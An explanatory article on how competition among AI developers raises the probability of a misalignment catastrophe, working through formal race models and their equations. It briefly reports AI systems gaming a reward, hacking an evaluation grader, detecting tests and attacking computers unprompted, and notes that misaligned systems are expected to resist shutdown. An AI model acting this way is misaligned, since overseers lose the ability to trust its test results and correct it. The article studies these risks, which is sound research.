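# How much competitive racing raises the probability of an AI misalignment catastrophe

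## What is being measured

In an AI race, companies or countries each try to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Many researchers think that such a race makes people more likely to lose control of the technology, and some of the racers agree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make this risk more acute. Such statements don't quantify the effect. Doing so requires specifying what counts as racing and what the world would look like without it.

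### Alignment and how it fails

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the problem largely to how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system receives a "reward" meant to reflect how well it does what its trainers want. The reward is only a proxy, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. A subtler problem is that trainers reward behaviour while knowing little about the reasons for it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, and the differences may appear only when the system is used in a different setting.

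A system far more capable than people could do catastrophic harm to them without hostility, as a side effect, for instance by consuming resources they need. Many researchers also expect a misaligned system to resist correction, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if the system has more power and is not switched off.

A small-scale case occurred in 2026 and involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without instructions to do so, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about a later swarm with the same misalignment and much greater abilities.

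A misalignment catastrophe is an outcome in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and humanity dies out or permanently loses control. The term does not cover a dictator who uses obedient AI, or a war between the United States and China over who gets AI first. Rendall and colleagues count war as a separate danger of the same race, so a race could be considerably worse than its effect on misalignment alone suggests.

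### Why build something one cannot control?

A developer could release a misaligned AI system without knowing it is misaligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that AI systems now find loopholes in evaluators' tests and can often detect that they are being tested, and it concludes that test results have become less trustworthy.

Developers also disagree about what is safe. If ten teams judge the same danger, each with some error, the team that underestimates it most will be the first to go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of teams grows.

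A developer might also see the danger clearly and proceed anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an economic argument for why. In standard investment theory, a large possible loss is a reason to wait, because the firm that makes the mistake bears the loss. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, is different because a misaligned system would harm winner and loser alike. If a developer expects its rival to deploy AGI soon, and thinks the rival's system no safer than its own, its expected loss from disaster is the same whether it goes first or second. That loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, but the prize for being first does. The paper concludes that rivals race as if the risk were absent, however large the catastrophe. But the argument requires the danger to be the same whoever goes first,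 so a developer that believed its own waiting made the world safer would still have a reason to wait.

### Who is racing in late 2026

The most visible race is between American companies. When President Trump met industry leaders at the White House in September 2026, the guests included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). These five companies are roughly the main American competitors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the government's terms for them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some training on safety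 grounds, though both acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively.

The other race is between the United States and China, which are months apart. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best proprietary ones, and found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips. Neither figure exactly measures the lead time, which is how long the leading developer could stop before its closest rival caught up, because companies hold models they have not released and an American company's closest rival may well be another American company.

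Whether China is racing is open to dispute. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of a matching effort in China. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also warn that China may start racing if it comes to share the American view that AI is a race. If they are right about the present, part of the danger that people now attribute to the race with China comes from a one-sided race in which the US overestimates China's effort.

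### The racing penalty

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival might get there first. Developers can also hurry for reasons unrelated to competitors. Amodei, for example, cites his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. A developer motivated only by hoping to bring cures sooner would move just as fast without rivals, so it would not be racing.

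It helps to define racing without reference to any harm it may cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" as rapid development and deployment for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk" that developers release unsafe systems. That definition is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but using it for measurement would rule out in advance the possibility that competition is harmless.

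The racing penalty is the difference between two probabilities:

racing penalty = P(misalignment catastrophe, with racing) − P(misalignment catastrophe, in a stated alternative without it)

The result is in percentage points and can be zero or negative. It would be zero if the danger lay entirely in the technology and nothing developers did could change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects this view, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Racing can affect all three.

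Most of the confusion comes from the second term in the subtraction, because people use "without the race" to mean at least three different scenarios.

In a coordinated slowdown, all leading developers slow together under an agreement or a rule. Nobody loses their place, and everyone gains time.

With a single project, one developer has no rivals, either because governments have merged the competing efforts or because the others were never close. The project faces no pressure from competitors, but it may still hurry for its own reasons, and there is no competing team that might spot its mistakes.

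In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or country slows down while its rivals keep racing. The party that slows either leaves the race or loses ground, and how much the slowdown achieves depends heavily on its lead time over its rivals.

The racing penalty depends heavily on which alternative racing is compared with. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% with racing, 8% under a coordinated slowdown, 13% with a single project, and 21% if only the most careful company slows down and a more careless one takes its place. The racing penalty is then 12, 7 or minus 1 percentage points. Two people who quote 12 and minus 1 may agree about every fact and differ only in the alternative they chose.

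Proposals tend to combine these categories. Amodei's plan starts with steps that Anthropic takes alone, continues with limits that companies in democratic countries would adopt together, and ends with coordination that includes authoritarian governments. The middle step is a coordinated slowdown among American companies but a unilateral one towards China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement.

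Any comparison between racing and a slowdown must also specify how long the slowdown lasts, because the risk that racing adds may differ between a one-year slowdown and a ten-year one. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

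The time period also matters, and the racing penalty should cover the whole transition to AI that exceeds human abilities, however long that takes. Suppose a slowdown only delayed a catastrophe from 2030 to 2035. Comparing the chances of catastrophe by 2032 would show a large gain in safety, even though the only benefit, while worth having, was five more years.

### Points and ratios

Saying that racing doubles or triples the risk, as people often do, doesn't show how many percentage points it adds. A rise from 2% to 6% and a rise from 20% to 60% both triple the risk, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 40. If the forecasts are right, the second race adds ten times as much to the expected number of catastrophes.

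An optimist and a pessimist about alignment can agree on the ratio of the risk with a race to the risk without one, and still disagree tenfold about what a slowdown is worth. A high starting risk also limits how large the ratio can be. Someone who puts the risk without a race at 40% cannot believe that racing triples it, because no probability exceeds 100%. Percentage points are better for deciding how much to give up to avoid a race, but a figure in points means little to a reader who does not know the risk without a race.

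### From competition to catastrophe

Competition does no damage by itself. It has to change something that developers do, and the literature describes five main routes:

- Powerful systems arrive sooner, which leaves less calendar time for anyone, inside the companies or outside them, to work out how to align them.
- Money, staff and computing power go to making systems more capable when they could have gone to safety research.
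- Developers test each system for a shorter time and miss faults that a longer look would have found.
- They deploy earlier, with doubts still open. Deployment includes use inside the company, where a new model can begin work on its successor before any customer has seen it.
- Rivals keep safety findings to themselves, so one developer may walk into a danger that another already knows about.

Rendall and colleagues stress lost time, diverted resources and secrecy, and add that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes shorter evaluation and earlier deployment to each developer's expectations about the others, which can have this effect even when they are false.

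A given alternative may close some routes and leave others open. If one company doubles its testing time, its own models become safer, but AI development worldwide barely slows. A single project has no competitor to hide its findings from, but it could still underfund its safety team. Competition also doesn't always increase the danger, so each of the five routes needs evidence, even if it is plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can offset the pressure, and that the effects need to be established in each setting.

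### Evidence without frequencies

Researchers cannot estimate the racing penalty from past frequencies, as insurers do with the risk of house fires, because no misalignment catastrophe has happened and the first could kill everyone. Even a count of catastrophes would not be enough, because measuring the penalty requires comparing worlds with a race to otherwise similar worlds without one, and we can observe only one world.

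The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would grow into a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades existing studies on whether their tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and rates the plausibility of loss of control on present evidence as weak. It attributes that rating to immature tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence of low risk, because the systems that could cause one may not exist yet.

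The remaining evidence is indirect. Formal models are used to work out how rational competitors would trade speed against safety under stated assumptions. They can produce exact numbers, but those numbers depend on the assumptions, and the models do not all support the same conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys this work and describes one well-known model in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe, and another in which a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

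Experiments observe how real people compete instead of assuming that competitors are rational. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while the researchers varied how large the risk could become. Unsafe choices were more closely tied to the state of the competition than to the level of risk. This is useful evidence about behaviour under pressure, but participants could lose only what was at stake in the game.

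Company records offer more direct evidence of how racing affects safety. They can show whether testing times shrank or safety budgets fell when a rival moved, but not how much those changes raise the probability of catastrophe. Researchers in other fields can measure how haste leads to smaller harms by counting failures across many hurried and unhurried projects, but their results are hard to apply to AI.

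Expert judgement is the only kind of evidence that addresses the probability of catastrophe directly, and it draws on all the other kinds. But it tends not to isolate the effect of racing. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an answer gives one probability, for whatever future the respondent had in mind, but estimating the racing penalty requires two, one with racing and one without.

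## The "racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race to the bottom in AI. It models how much safety rational teams would give up to finish first when a careless winner would ruin everyone, including itself. The model is short enough to work through by hand, and later researchers still extend it. It was first published as an eight-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then as a journal article in 2016.

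### The rules of the game

Some number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. The authors draw c at random between 0 and a maximum μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely and each team's draw independent of the others. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

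score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, explains that e = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

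Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so the maximum capability μ measures how widely ability can vary among teams relative to that penalty. When μ is 10, a weak team gains only one point by dropping every precaution, while ability can be worth up to ten, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. When μ is 0.1, differences in ability hardly matter and the most reckless team nearly always wins.

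Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams could reach it gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows how good they are

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would achieve it.

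Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, so turning a loss into a win is worth e, provided the AI is safe, which has probability s:

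gain = ε × se/μ

Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster:

loss = ε × 1/n

In equilibrium the two balance, so se/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, teams choose complete safety and there is no risk. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Safety does not fall to zero, because the gain from cutting it shrinks as s falls. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team that takes no safety precautions is racing to take over a world that will be worth nothing, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one.

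With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams each choose s = 1/5, which gives an 80% risk. Adding teams changes only the expected loss from reducing safety. A team with four rivals wins one race in five, so its own lack of safety seldom harms it, but reducing safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would against one rival.

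### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The authors look for a rule that all teams follow and under which the most capable team always wins. A team then wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against loss as before gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

for teams with x below en − e + 1, while stronger teams choose complete safety. Weak teams take the risks. They rarely win anyway, so they have little to lose by making their few victories more dangerous. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster is

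1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

In the version with public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader has chosen safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and a win at that level is worth only about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can afford to raise its safety until those two amounts are equal, at

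s = Δ/e

or to complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses s = 0.4. The runner-up could win only by dropping below 0.2, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.2 to it. The average risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 0%, 33% or 42%, depending only on what they know about each other's capability and their own. If they know neither, the formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/2. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If each knows both capabilities, the leader is completely safe when the gap between them is at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other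 three quarters of cases, the leader's risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

The formulas give these risks for teams at maximum enmity:

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

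### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues draw four findings from this. The least surprising is that, whatever the teams know, the risk never rises as capability becomes more important (a higher μ). This is because cutting corners then brings less advantage. Near μ = 0, where ability hardly counts, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The researchers think people can do little about μ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

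Reducing enmity offers more scope for lowering the risk. With two uninformed teams and μ = 1, the risk is 50% at e = 1, 33% at e = 0.75 and zero at e = 0.5. "Racing to the Precipice" recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues examine another way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profits from AI. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad. They start from a race they consider neither especially safe nor especially dangerous, with two informed teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The model gives this race a risk of 23%. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes whose gain they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster, then by their formulas effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and the risk to 15%. If they pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero.

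Adding teams generally raises the risk of catastrophe. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each bears less of the danger it creates as the number of teams grows. If all capabilities are public, having more teams tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

With private information, however, more teams can reduce the risk, so the model does not support the claim that fewer developers are always safer. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%, but at μ = 5 the same change lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%. At μ = 5, the capability below which a team cuts safety rises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five, so a larger share of teams take risks. But the winner is still rarely below that threshold, 9% of the time with two teams and 8% with five. When it is, it tends to be closer to the threshold with five teams and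 so takes less risk, 1/6 on average compared with 1/3.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that ignorance of teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them in its model. A weak team that knows its own capability can tell that it is weak and take more risks. If teams know everyone's capabilities, two strong teams can tell that they are nearly tied. This second case is more dangerous when μ is large. A weak team can win only if all n teams are weak, and the probability of that falls roughly as 1/μⁿ. Two teams can be close at any level of ability, so the probability of a near tie falls only as 1/μ.

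Whether public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends on enmity. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams face a 42% risk of disaster if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private. The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck and finds public information riskier than private only when small leads nearly guarantee victory.

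The question matters more now than in 2013 because AI companies publish test results, outsiders rank their models, and each company has a fair idea of how it compares with its rivals, though not of what they have yet to release. That is much closer to public information than to none. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom raised a related worry, that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that slowed it down.

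### A lone team is perfectly safe

The formulas apply only when there are at least two teams. A lone team chooses s = 1 because it wins whatever it does, so cutting safety would only make its AI more dangerous.

A lone team never fails in this model, so all of the risk comes from racing. The racing penalty is 42 percentage points for the two informed teams above and 80 points for the five uninformed ones with μ = 1. Neither figure could have been negative, because no race can be safer than zero risk.

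Armstrong and colleagues built that result into the model's rules. A team can always achieve complete safety by giving up one point of score, and it knows exactly how safe its AI is. Real developers can't count on either. If the best attainable safety level were below 1, even a lone team would carry some risk, and racing would account for only part of the total. Speed is also useful in the model only for beating rivals, so a lone team never hurries.

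If all the teams agreed on s = 1, the race would be as safe as having a lone team. Each team's score would fall by the same amount, so its chance of winning would not change. For two uninformed teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the agreement would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5. The equilibrium is therefore bad for the teams as well as for everyone else, but it persists because each team would gain by cheating on the agreement.

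The paper doesn't analyze a unilateral slowdown, but its model can be used to estimate the effect of one. If one of the same two teams chooses complete safety while its rival stays at s = 0.5, the cautious team wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls from 50% to about 44%. But if the rival sees the change and makes its own best choice, it raises its safety to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The cautious team then wins a third of the time, and the risk falls to 12%. The racing penalty relative to a unilateral slowdown is therefore 6 percentage points if the rival doesn't notice or adjust and 38 points if it responds with its best choice. The second figure is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow down alone, but it depends on the rival knowing how dangerous its own AI is and being able to make it safer at will.

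### One choice, one winner

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, before the race, and keeps it to the end. Real developers can change course. A company that had neglected safety for years might stop and reconsider when its systems began to look dangerous, but it might also drop its precautions in the last months if a rival caught up. The model cannot show which is more likely. "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges that one could replace the single choice with a process that unfolds over time.

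In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that choose between racing and pausing. One limitation they list for their version is that each country moves only once. They expect that a country with more than one move would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead. They also question whether the race ends when someone wins, since a loser might still build its own AI and cause a disaster that the winner's precautions would not prevent.

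Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. He doubted that safety and capability always trade off, since customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. Where that is true, competition would lead teams to add precautions to improve their scores, the opposite of what happens in the model. He thought the model was mainly useful for probing assumptions and prompting richer models.

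The enmity scale is also easy to misread. In the earlier model, a low enmity already covers the case where a catastrophe is worse for a country than winning is good, though Roussel and colleagues present this case as a departure from that model. Suppose a developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a catastrophe at −9. Compared with winning safely, it loses 1 if the rival wins safely and 10 if there is a catastrophe, so e is 0.1. For two informed teams with μ = 1, the risk at that enmity is about 10%, compared with 67% at e = 1. Developers who really believed that a misalignment catastrophe would kill everyone, and who thought their rivals tolerable, would be near the bottom of the scale.

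### Direction without size

The model shows that a race can lower safety even when every team is rational, knows the odds and will suffer from the disaster. It also gives reasons to expect more risk from closely matched rivals who dislike each other and can gain a lot by cutting corners. These results help explain how racing could raise the risk, but they are weaker evidence about whether real competition raises it on balance. The model assumes that a lone team is perfectly safe, so adding rivals cannot lower the risk. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes its guidance for safer AI conditional on the results holding up in "more realistic models and analysis".

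The size of the risk depends on μ and e, which nobody has measured. Under public information, only the ratio μ/e matters for a given number of teams. With two teams, a ratio of 0.5 gives a risk of 83%, and a ratio of 10 gives a risk of about 10%. No observation of the AI industry so far rules out either ratio.

Measuring the model's score in units of time shows how uncertain its risk estimate is. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, roughly Raschka's figure for China's best open-weight model, and enmity is at its maximum. If complete safety would take three months of extra work, the leader can do all of it, and the risk is zero. If it would take a year, the leader does a quarter of it, and the risk is 75%. If it would take five years, the risk is 95%. With enmity at 0.1, the risk falls to zero in the one-year case and 50% in the five-year case. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long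 alignment will take, and across the range of their disagreement the model would give almost any probability of catastrophe.

Researchers who extend the model, or build on the same idea, have not estimated how much racing raises the risk either. Bova and colleagues choose their values for illustration. Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing country has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, and that a pausing country has none. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Armstrong and colleagues only for the direction of the effect. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and states that its numbers "are not estimates" of catastrophe risk.

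## Models of the trade between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, each team starts with a given ability, and precautions subtract from its score. In many later models, a company has a limited budget of money, staff and computing power, which it divides between making AGI safer and reaching it sooner. Economists can use these models to study how the risk changes when companies merge or get more computing power.

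### Dividing a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe the paper as adding market structure to the earlier race model.

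If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and the probability of doom once it arrives goes up.

In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI on average only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of AGI is negative, but firms still race. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The authors think this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology and call for regulation while spending billions on building it. But leaders who think their own company is more careful than its rivals might behave the same way, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the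 industry has passed the critical size.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk of doom if the number of firms is below the critical size, but it increases that risk if there are more firms.

### A race with numbers

A much simpler model of a race, with invented rules and numbers, shows how these results can fit together. Identical firms share a pool of resources that would produce AGI in a year, on average, if all of it went into speed. Each firm puts a fraction *a* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and the chance that its AGI causes doom is also *a*. The first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, but every firm loses 50 if it causes doom. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

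Reaching AGI first is worth 100(1 − a) − 50a, or 100 − 150a, to a firm. Its chance of getting there at any moment is proportional to a, so its prospects depend on a(100 − 150a), which grows at a rate of 100 − 300a as the firm shifts resources to speed. But reaching AGI also ends the race, and the firm gives up U, the value it expects from letting the race continue. It therefore shifts resources to speed until

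100 − 300a = U, which gives a = (100 − U)/300

A firm that expects to do well out of the race has something to protect, so it spends more on safety. Solving for U as well gives these results:

| Firms | Risk of doom | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5.7 years | +73 |
| 2 | 28% | 3.6 years | +22 |
| 4 | 33% | 3.0 years | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 2.8 years | −10 |

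The critical size in this race is four firms. With eight, each firm expects to lose 10 when AGI arrives, but dropping out would be worse. If the other seven carried on as before, a firm that left would have no chance of winning the prize and would still face a 36% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 18.

If every firm's resources increase tenfold, AGI arrives sooner, so firms discount its value less. With two firms, that value is positive, so U rises and the risk falls from 27.9% to 25.5%. With four firms, neither U nor the risk changes. With eight firms, the value is negative, so U falls further below zero and the risk rises from 35.9% to 36.7%.

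Even without competitors, a firm in this model accepts an 18% risk because it is impatient, whereas the lone firm in the 2013 model was perfectly safe. Competition adds 10 percentage points to that risk with two firms and 18 with eight.

Some of the policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues discuss rely on the same logic. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its rivals have more to gain and less to fear from waiting, so they slow down too. A cautious public project could have the same effect. Limits on computing power are harder to judge, since in a market with few firms they could leave less of it for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such measures improve welfare only in some environments.

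### Whether more rivals make it worse

One of the three had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), two rivals can be the worst case, and adding more rivals makes developers less reckless.

In one model, each of N developers chooses x, how freely its AI may act. A freer AI is a stronger product, but a catastrophe follows if the highest x on the market exceeds an unknown threshold. A developer's chance of winning is its xᵅ divided by the sum of all developers' xᵅ. A developer whose x is below the highest weakens its product without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all choose the same x. The developer that most wants to win determines how high that x is.

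For a level of x below the maximum to hold, it must satisfy

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε(x)

where π is the most eager developer's prize, measured against a catastrophe that costs it 1, and ε(x) is roughly the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. The left side measures the pull towards recklessness. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, it is 0.10 for two developers, 0.07 for five and 0.04 for ten. Two is the worst number whenever the prize is worth less than a catastrophe would cost.

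With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins. Each developer is also less likely to win, but would still die in a catastrophe, however many rivals there are. In the 2013 model at maximum enmity, by contrast, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, so a team with little chance of winning has little reason to be careful. Polborn's assumption that losing is less bad than a catastrophe seems closer to the situation of an AI company's managers, who would survive losing to a competitor and probably remain rich.

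The two papers also hold different things constant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among however many firms there are, while Polborn lets each developer loosen its restrictions at no direct cost. Merging five companies into two lowers the risk in the first model but can raise it in Polborn's. In both models, a single developer is safer than two.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on the effect of adding labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power goes to capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up before dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay cuts the industry's cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time, by at least

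Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that binds all the labs, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a cut in the hazard of only 0.25%, because the whole hazard counts and no lab's odds of winning change.

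The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, compared with 6% under the common rule. In these calculations, each lab accounts for a smaller part of the hazard as labs are added. If each lab's hazard stays the same instead, each lab may slow down as more labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

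For three labs, the racing penalty compared with a coordinated slowdown is therefore 69 percentage points. But the slowdown lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 months. If the slowdown can add at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%, a penalty of 28 points. Both results depend heavily on the assumed 75% risk and on κ, which the paper calibrates so that three labs race at the assumed speed.

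### What a small lead is worth

All these models need a rule for turning a lead into a victory. In the 2013 model, whoever is ahead wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states racing to use a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them, and they let the effect of a lead on the chance of victory vary. They call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

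Decisiveness also explains why they find public information riskier than private information only in nearly winner-take-all races. States that learn they are evenly matched have more reason to sacrifice safety, especially if a tiny sacrifice may settle the outcome. But a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to, and this effect outweighs the first when luck matters more.

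Decisive races are also more dangerous in other models. In Polborn's model, α measures decisiveness, and above some value of α developers drop all restrictions, even if they care very little about winning compared with surviving. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, κ measures how much arriving early affects who wins. Halving κ lowers the risk from 75% to 49%, and setting it to zero lowers the risk to 12%.

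AI companies a few months behind the leader still find customers, so the commercial race has not been very decisive so far. That may change if a lead of a few months allows one company to automate its research and pull away from the others. The final stage of the race could then be far more decisive than any earlier stage.

The other way to weaken the incentive is to shrink the prize, as the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study would do. The hurdle formula above also suggests that this would lower the risk. If each of three labs gave away half the prize, π would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the hurdle from 8.3% to 5.8%, which would put the risk between 53% and 75%. The clause covers only money, so it would do little to weaken the motive of a company or government that wants to be first for the sake of power.

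### How unsafe conduct spreads

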